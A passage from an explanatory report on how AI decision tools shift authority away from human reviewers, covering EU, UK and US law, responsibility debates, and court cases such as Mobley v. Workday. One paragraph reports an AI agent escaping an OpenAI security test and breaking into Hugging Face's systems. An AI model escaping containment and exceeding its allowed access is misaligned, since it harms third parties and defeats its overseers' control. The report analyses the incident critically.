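These interpretations prevent a provider from using a token reviewer to avoid the rules. But if human involvement does not affect a system's classification, the classification stays the same when people stop being involved. A high-risk system remains high-risk, so the duty to oversee it continues. A system that was exempt because a caseworker was going to do the real assessment remains exempt, at least on paper, after the caseworker stops doing it.

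#### When the customer changes the purpose

Article 25(1) comes closest to dealing with a gradual change in use. It gives a customer the provider's duties if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A housing office that started using a summarising tool to decide applications could therefore become the provider in law.

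It is less clear whether this applies when nobody chose the new purpose. A manager who tells staff to approve whatever the summary favours has clearly changed what the tool is for. But if caseworkers each read a little less of the file every month, it is hard to identify who changed the purpose, or when. A regulator could argue that an organisation can change a tool's purpose through its conduct. The office could reply that its staff still use the tool to summarise files, as the vendor intended. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may address this.

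Article 25 may also discourage an office from examining how its caseworkers use the tool. An office that concludes it has become a provider has to document and assess a product it did not build. The original vendor normally has to help, but not if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An office that never checks avoids this work unless a regulator finds out.

#### Why these duties do not apply yet

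The duties for systems on the high-risk list were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the amendment became applicable on 27 July, less than a week before the original date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Providers that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026.

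The guidelines are not final either. The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups thought the draft risked covering too many systems. The compliance company Secure Privacy reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission had not published one by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

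Older tools may stay outside the rules for longer. According to the draft, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For a private insurer's older tool, a redesign could trigger the duties, but a large change in how officers use the same software would not.

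### Rules that depend on whether a person decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The GDPR also entitles people subject to such a decision to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

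Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person signs it, for example if an official routinely applies an automated result without having any real influence on it. The guidelines require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

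The housing office may therefore already be making solely automated decisions. That depends on whether the caseworker had any influence on the result. The office does not record this, so the file for an application that a caseworker studied for an hour looks the same as the file for one approved in ten seconds.

Neither California's law on denials of care nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifies how closely a person has to examine each case.

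#### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice looked beyond the formal position in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and told it to erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score, 85.96%, and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a business secret. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse did not uphold her complaint, so she went to court.

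On a formal view, SCHUFA only supplied a credit score and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that lenders refused applicants with insufficient scores "in almost all cases".

The court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. If the lender alone had counted as the decision-maker, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

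In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority instead of formal authority. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision at a bank that uses no other criterion, but not at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. Under the court's reasoning, a score could therefore become a decision at a single bank over two years, without any change in the software, as staff stop considering anything else.

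This makes the judgment hard to apply. A credit agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. But it may be unable to find out that a bank's loan officers have started to follow the score automatically. An applicant is even less likely to know. In the SCHUFA case, the facts came out because one applicant took her refusal to court.

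The court did not specify how often a lender has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A high refusal rate would not prove that it does, because people with low scores may usually be unable to repay. The judgment concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so courts may still have to decide how it applies when an employee relies on their own organisation's tool. The authorities' 2018 guidelines suggest the result would be similar.

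#### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

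The UK test concerns what the person contributed, while the SCHUFA judgment concerned how much the outcome depended on the score, so the two can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A caseworker who studies every file and agrees with the tool 97 times out of 100 is meaningfully involved, although someone who saw only the agreement rate might conclude that the tool decides. A caseworker who reads nothing and occasionally rejects a recommendation on a hunch contributes much less, even if their agreement rate is lower.

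The UK test is therefore better suited to detecting a shift of authority, but failing it has milder consequences. The UK now restricts solely automated decisions mainly when they use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. In most other cases, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

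Under these rules, a British office could lawfully let a tool take over many decisions if it provided the safeguards. But an office that wrongly believes its staff still make the decisions will not provide them. The people affected would then not learn that the decisions were automated, and would be unlikely to ask for a human review.

### Agencies that classify their own tools

In the United States, federal agencies judge for themselves whether their AI needs extra safeguards. The White House Office of Management and Budget set the current rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum already used the phrase "principal basis".

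Agencies that use high-impact AI must assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, train their staff and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

On paper, this is a good test of real authority. A tool's output can be a principal basis for a decision no matter who signs it, and under the memorandum AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Because the output only has to be "a principal basis", not the only one, a tool can qualify even if officials also consider other evidence. The test's weakness is that the agency that wants to use the tool also applies it. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude that a particular tool with a listed use does not meet the definition.

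#### The homeland security department's reasons

The Department of Homeland Security reached that conclusion about several tools in its published inventory of AI uses. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) discusses one of them, a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals in camera images, estimates whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. The department classified the tower as not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

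The department has a reasonable argument. An alert does not establish that anyone has broken the law, and whether agents arrest someone should depend on what they find when they go and look. The Border Patrol has used ground sensors for decades, and these also show agents where to go without determining what happens next. If every alarm counted as high-impact, assessing simple equipment would take up time that agencies could spend on tools used to judge individuals.

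Froude, a research analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, disagrees. Border agents cannot watch the whole border, so in Froude's view they depend on the tower to know where to go, and its classification of an object is the principal basis for sending them. A resulting arrest has legal consequences, and even an encounter with armed agents can affect a migrant's safety.

This argument is strong because the definition covers actions as well as decisions, and sending agents to a particular place is an action even if an arrest requires a further decision. The tower also resembles the insurance office's ranking, which determined what claims got a close look. It is less clear whether sending agents to meet someone affects that person significantly enough to satisfy the definition.

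How much an AI's output influences a reviewer depends on what else the reviewer knows. In the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, partly because they could compare it with what the caller had told them. Froude's more general argument, that people cannot review an AI's output independently because they cannot forget it, therefore goes too far.

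According to Froude, the department left several other tools out of the high-impact category because it did not fully rely on their output. That reason does not fit the memorandum's definition, because an agency can use an output as a principal basis for a decision without relying on it completely.

#### When a correct classification goes out of date

A fair classification can become wrong when people change how they use a tool. Suppose border agents at first combine the tower's alerts with regular patrols and calls from residents, but after staff cuts they respond only to the alerts. The tower now has much more influence over whom they meet, but the department could leave the tower's inventory entry unchanged because the software still only sends alerts.

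The department would have to reopen a decision that saves it work in order to correct the entry. The inventory at least gives it a regular chance to do so, and critics like Froude can challenge its published reasons. EU providers also assess their own exemptions, but a separate authority can investigate and fine them. The US memorandum includes no comparable penalty for an agency that misclassifies a tool.

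### Approvals that happen only once

Many organisations examine a tool most thoroughly before they start using it. They test its accuracy, assess its risks and describe who will check its output. An assessment based on the UK asylum pilot would have described specialists checking every summary, but the department later dropped that safeguard.

Some laws do require updates. From December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers must update the information if they consider that any of it has changed. The GDPR also requires organisations to review some of their data protection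 assessments when the risks change.

An organisation that took Article 27 seriously would have to revise its assessment when reviewers stopped opening files. However, the duty to update depends on the deployer realising that something has changed. A manager can easily notice a new model or a new group of users, but may not notice that reviewers are gradually reading less, especially if they still approve every case on time and under their own names.

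### Records that show only a signature

Rules can require a person to approve something without creating any evidence of what that person did. The AI Act is unusually strict about human checks on remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

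The system has to log who the two reviewers were, when someone used it, which database it searched and which images led to a match. It does not have to log what the reviewers compared or how long they spent, so a quick glance at a match can leave the same record as a careful examination.

A regulator who inspects such a log can confirm that the organisation followed the procedure. The detectives who arrested Robert Williams also nominally followed procedure by using a witness, but the witness's evidence depended on the facial recognition match.

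#### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green argues that the problem is more basic than poor records. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, others require officials to keep the discretion to override it, and others require their involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly cannot.

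Green adds that these policies can make matters worse because a promise of human review falsely reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial tool. It also lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility for the tool's failures to front-line staff.

Green would therefore require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The agency could adopt it only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved that justification.

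#### Can better institutions make oversight work?

In the best reply to Green, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute accepts that individual reviewers are unreliable. Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that democracies already have ways of getting acceptable decisions from fallible people. Officials must give reasons and serve limited terms, some decisions are made collectively, and courts can review the results. Laux proposes applying similar principles to the people who oversee AI, so that the system does not depend on each of them being competent and attentive.

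The child-welfare study gives this reply some support, because the staff in it had their own information. If oversight fails mainly because reviewers lack time and independent information, an organisation can improve it while keeping human review.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, points out that an organisation may include a person for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating applicants with dignity or making sure that somebody can explain a decision. A housing applicant might value a conversation with a caseworker even if the caseworker rarely changes the outcome. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it does not justify telling the applicant that the caseworker has checked the tool's work.

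Although Green and Laux disagree, neither would trust a reviewer just because a policy requires one. Green's criticism is convincing against policies that require oversight without testing it. But both stages of his remedy take place before an agency adopts the tool, so reviewers could do well in the initial test and become less careful later. An agency would have to repeat the test to find out, which fits Laux's approach of continuing to check the reviewers.

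### One ranking tool under three legal tests

To compare the tests, suppose two identical public employers, one in Germany and one in the US federal government, both buy a tool that ranks job applicants by how well they match a vacancy. They buy it in January 2028, when the postponed EU duties will apply. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

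Each month, 300 people apply. At first, recruiters read all 300 applications and use the software's ranking only to decide the order. Then they read about ten fewer each month. After two years, they read the top 60, and the other 240 applicants receive a standard rejection. The software has not changed, and the staff manual still requires a recruiter to assess every application.

| Test | As bought | Two years later |
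|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: what is the tool's intended purpose? | High-risk, because it ranks job applicants | Still high-risk, for the same reason |
| GDPR Article 22: is the decision solely automated? | No, because a recruiter assesses every application | Almost certainly yes for the 240 unread applications; for the other 60, it depends on how carefully recruiters assess them |
| US memorandum M-25-21: is the output a principal basis for the decision? | Probably not, because the ranking affects only the reading order | Yes for the 240 rejections, though the agency has to recognise this itself |

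The tool's classification under the AI Act is the same before and after recruiters stop reading most of the applications. This helps the applicants, because the employer has to oversee the tool from the first day, but it also means the classification cannot alert anyone to the change. If the vendor had sold a simpler tool that only filed applications by vacancy, it could have claimed an exemption, and the exemption would not have lapsed just because recruiters became less careful.

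Under Article 22, the answer changes for some applicants long before the two years are over. In the first month that recruiters leave ten applications unread, those ten people may be rejected on the ranking alone. Unless an exception applied, the German employer could be breaking the law from then on. A British employer could usually continue if it told the applicants and offered them the required safeguards, but one that relied on its manual would believe it did not have to.

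The US agency should now treat the tool as high-impact. It could instead argue, much as the homeland security department did about the tower, that the software only sorts applications and a recruiter chooses whom to hire. That would be a fair description for the top 60 applicants. Nobody read the other 240 applications, but the people who sent them do not know that, so they have no particular reason to appeal.

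## Who is held responsible when something goes wrong?

When an AI tool has shaped a harmful decision, people can blame the person who signed it, the organisation that employs that person or the vendor that sold the tool. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them always deserves the blame. The best-known court cases concern companies, and none has depended on whether staff gradually stopped checking the tool's work.

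Suppose the housing office refuses an applicant with a serious lung disease because the tool's summary omitted a doctor's letter. The caseworker signed the refusal without opening the file. A manager had set targets that left little time to open files, technical staff had installed the update that added suggested outcomes, and the vendor had built the tool.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. Normally the operator is responsible for what happens when a machine works as expected, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Both judgements assume that somebody could have predicted and controlled what the candle did. A machine that keeps learning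 in use may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The housing case fits this argument only partly. Many workplace tools do not learn while people use them, and the Home Office's IPIC just applies rules that staff wrote. Proper testing would have shown that the housing tool drops some letters, though nobody could have predicted that it would drop this one. The caseworker didn't know about the letter because they hadn't opened the file, which has little to do with machine learning.

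*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four problems, some of which also arise with software that doesn't learn. Matthias's problem is a gap in culpability, where nobody fairly deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct, as when the caseworker cannot tell the applicant why the application failed. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that make decisions about them. A gap in active responsibility arises when people who build or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

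An organisation can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. The city could compensate the applicant and discipline the manager but still be unable to explain the refusal or prevent another like it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. People already expect explanations, apologies and repairs from those who neither intended nor foresaw a harm. A restaurant owner apologises and pays when a supplier's bad oysters make customers ill, even if nobody in the kitchen could have known.

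This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could be responsible for the housing refusal, since the applicant can approach several people. But these practices work only if somebody finds out what happened. If the applicant never learns that a tool summarised the file, and the office keeps no record of what the caseworker read, nobody will know whom to ask for an explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

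The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that the wrong person would be blamed when an automated system failed. Her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

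In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, named her distraction in its finding of probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

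Vasquez was at fault because she was watching a show when her job was to watch the road. But Uber had made such a lapse more likely and had removed the second person who might have caught it. Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible, while Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family.

Who takes the blame seems to depend on who assigns it. Victims who sue usually choose a defendant that can pay, so the city of Detroit paid for the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, and the families in the nH Predict case sued the insurer. Prosecutors and disciplinary panels look for an individual who broke a rule. Companies may also blame an individual for a failure, as Amazon did when it attributed the Kiro outage to user error. Elish's argument rests on a few cases, so we cannot use it to estimate how often operators take the blame unfairly.

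### What gradual change adds

People can lose control of something and still be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, a manager who openly hands decisions to software is responsible for that choice when the software fails.

Nobody at the housing office chose to let the tool decide applications. The caseworkers, the technical staff and the manager who raised a target everyone was already meeting could each give a sensible reason for what they did.

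The US Air Force faced a similar difficulty after the Black Hawk shootdown, to which many people had contributed through small departures from procedure. It court-martialled only one officer, Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers aboard the AWACS plane, and a military jury acquitted him in 1995. Others received administrative penalties. A trial has to establish what one person did wrong, which is hard when the failure came from many people's habits in combination.

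Someone can still be at fault even if nobody decided to shift responsibility to the tool. For two years, the housing manager could have compared a sample of decisions with the files but did not. Responsibility belongs to whoever had the job of checking or, if nobody had that job, to whoever divided up the work. Any missed warning looks obvious after a disaster, so it is fairer to judge managers on whether they made reasonable checks than on whether they foresaw the particular failure.

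The caseworker's contribution is the easiest to prove because the file contains a name and a date. Failing to read a file is not normally an excuse. But if sixty waiting files average 50 pages and each page takes a minute, reading alone takes 50 hours, more than a working week. The caseworker is still formally answerable for examining the files, even though the office made that almost impossible.

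### Do people still feel responsible?

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI limits their choices. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and then had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all.

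A simulated AI greyed out actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The correct action was available in each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

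People with only one permitted action felt less responsible than those in every other group. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. The one-option group also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. This fits the usual philosophical view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough about what they were doing.

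It is less clear whether participants shifted the blame to the AI. The abstract reports no change in how they judged the AI's responsibility, but the paper's results include a significant difference in those judgments between the one-option and six-option groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

An insurance officer can always pay, reduce or refuse a claim, so the experiment suggests that the officer may still feel responsible while following the tool almost every time. The recruiter who moved candidates on "almost blindly" also felt responsible. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence of being in control. However, the experiment is only loosely comparable to office work. Its participants supervised a simulated drone with nothing at stake and could see the AI's restrictions on the screen, whereas officers may not notice how much a heavy workload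 has narrowed their choices.

Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer such "pseudo-choices" to keep people feeling responsible. An employer could do much the same by providing a "reject" button that employees don't have time to use.

The AI's restrictions did improve accuracy in this task, but only when they left people with one option. People with two options did no better than those with six. Those with one option had nothing to decide, which raises the question of why anyone should hold them responsible for the result.

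### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Responsibility is easiest to assign when customers use the tool directly, without an employee involved. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that Moffatt could apply for the discount after travelling. Another page of the website contradicted this, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

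Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission", according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, as Thompson reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

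The principle that a company is responsible for what its automated systems do is older than chatbots. In 1972, a US appeals court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had produced.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is weak authority for harder cases. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not explain what precautions would have been enough. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that the airline might have had a defence if it had shown how it trained and tested the chatbot.

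Also, no employee had signed off on what the chatbot told Moffatt. If the chatbot had advised an employee who then repeated the mistake to Moffatt, the airline would probably still have owed the money, but it could have treated the mistake internally as the employee's failure to check.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US case about job applications raises the harder question of whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers formally make. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

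#### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer. But the laws on race, age and disability define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. This applies whether a person or software performs the function.

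Lin illustrated the need for this rule with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the employer didn't know and the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". As in the philosophers' gap, everyone has an excuse, but this is a gap in legal liability, which a court can close by interpreting a statute.

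The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software takes no part in choosing whom to hire. But Workday's tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency, but did not dismiss his claim that its tools had a discriminatory effect.

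#### When did the employers delegate?

The agent theory applies only if employers delegated something, which is hard to show if control shifted gradually. The law firm Seyfarth commented that most employers might not describe their use of AI tools as delegating rejections. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process".

That describes formal authority, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported a test closer to real authority. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* reports that the commission argued a vendor may be an employer's agent when the employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs for it. On that view, an employer could delegate through its conduct, without putting anything in writing.

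This would deal with gradual change, but it would also make a vendor's liability depend on how its customers habitually use the tool, much as the SCHUFA judgment does for credit agencies.

#### Where the case stands

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) calls the standard for this preliminary step a "low bar". The collective covers people whose applications went through Workday's AI features. It leaves out applicants screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026).

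In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software screens out disabled people by using indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that Workday could also be liable under California law to applicants who live outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its California headquarters. In September the plaintiffs asked for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability.

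Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. In the plaintiffs' statements, applicants reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

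That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. Columbus' BIN 1230 gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026): more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An expert would have to compare age groups' success rates with and without the AI to see whether it made a difference. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

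Workday's argument about individual employers is stronger. If whether Workday was an agent depends on how much each employer's recruiters relied on the tool, thousands of applicants may each have to prove different facts, and few could afford to do that alone. The plaintiffs' best answer is that they are challenging one common scoring system, regardless of what recruiters did afterwards. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate or that the company acted as an employer's agent.

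### Who should answer for the harm?

Blaming the tool would achieve little because, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, an AI has no career or professional standing to lose. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben objects to calling the agent "rogue", because people at OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed.

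#### The person who signed

Holding people responsible for the decisions they sign gives them a reason to read the file and object when something looks wrong. This works if they have the time, information and authority to act on their doubts. Otherwise, it mostly encourages them to protect themselves. A caseworker who expects blame only for overriding the tool will follow it more closely, while one who expects blame for every mistake may refuse to use it or quit.

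Blaming the caseworker who signed a decision can encourage an office to keep requiring signatures that serve no other purpose. If the office can answer every complaint by disciplining a caseworker, it has less reason to find out whether caseworkers can do the checks it assigns them.

#### The organisation

The organisation chooses the tool, sets the workload and can compare hundreds of decisions, which no single caseworker can do. Making the organisation liable therefore puts pressure on those best able to notice a gradual change. DeBardeleben agrees that organisations should be liable but argues that unless liability leads to controls before an AI acts, it will matter only in the investigation afterwards.

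An organisation that is liable only for problems it knew about has a reason not to look for them. Making it liable for the harm whether or not it knew removes that reason. Connecticut has taken a step in this direction for employers. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a state law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

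Individual claims may still be too small to change what companies do. A large airline can pay C$650.88 many times before fixing a chatbot becomes cheaper, and most people who lose a small amount will never sue. Liability has more effect when many people can bring a case together or a regulator can act for them, so the March hearing in *Mobley* matters beyond Workday.

#### The vendor

Holding a vendor liable would encourage it to test its tool more thoroughly than most customers could, and to correct a fault for all of them at once. But a vendor cannot see whether a customer's staff still read the files, and holding it liable when they don't would punish it for something it doesn't control.

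Vendors may also respond by making customers choose more of the settings, even if the customers barely understand them, since screening on an employer's own criteria counts as the employer's act in *Mobley*. In 2026, the court also ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of one feature confidential, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results for legal advice. Confidentiality may make vendors more willing to test, as plaintiffs cannot use the results against them. But Strydom warns employers that they cannot count on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions.

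In the housing case, the office should answer to the applicant, no matter which of its staff or suppliers contributed to the mistake. It could then seek some of the cost from the vendor if, for example, the vendor knew that its summaries often left out medical letters and hadn't warned its customers. The caseworker should answer for what they could have done, which may have been little more than telling the manager that nobody had time to open the files. If the caseworker did that and the manager kept the same targets, the manager bears much more of the responsibility.

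## How can an organisation tell that the division of work has moved?

An organisation can find out whether work has shifted from staff to an AI tool by testing whether staff notice the tool's mistakes, comparing decisions made with and without it, and counting the cases that nobody reads. It is most likely to already have the agreement rate, which is the share of the tool's outputs that reviewers accept, because the software can record this automatically. But that rate may hardly change even if reviewers almost stop checking the outputs.

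### Why the agreement rate is a poor guide

Suppose a tool is right with probability a, and reviewers accept every correct output, catch a share c of the mistakes and accept the rest. The agreement rate is then a + (1 − a)(1 − c).

If the insurance office's tool is right 95% of the time and officers catch 80% of its mistakes, they agree with it in 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 96% of cases. If they catch only 10%, they agree with it in 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 99.5% of cases. The agreement rate rises by 3.5 percentage points, and wrong decisions per 1,000 cases from 10 to 45.

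An audit that reports overrides gives a clearer signal, because overrides fall from 40 to five per 1,000 cases. But they would also fall to five if the tool became right 99.5% of the time and officers caught every remaining mistake. To tell which has happened, the auditor needs a separate estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Experienced staff could provide one by redeciding a random sample of cases, including some where the officer accepted the recommendation. If they find the tool wrong in 5% of cases and officers override only 0.5%, the officers are catching at most a tenth of its mistakes.

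Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. If r is the share of correct outputs they reject, the agreement rate is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − c). Officers who catch five of the tool's 50 mistakes but also reject 35 of its 950 correct recommendations make 40 overrides, as many as the careful officers. They issue 80 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if they had accepted every recommendation.

| Tool is right | Mistakes caught | Correct outputs rejected | Agreement rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
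|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | None | 96% | 10 |
| 95% | 10% | None | 99.5% | 45 |
| 99.5% | 100% | None | 99.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 10% | 35 of 950 | 96% | 80 |

Frequent overrides do not prove that people are reviewing carefully. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper argues that these overrides contain valuable clinical judgement, but clinicians may also dismiss alerts out of habit.

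The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log each override with the reason for it (*Human review*, part of its audit guidance). An auditor could use the reasons to separate the five good overrides from the 35 bad ones. But the log would not include the 45 mistakes that officers accepted, so the auditor has to sample accepted cases too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests sampling, for example, 10% of decision logs (*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, 2026).

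### Seeded-error tests

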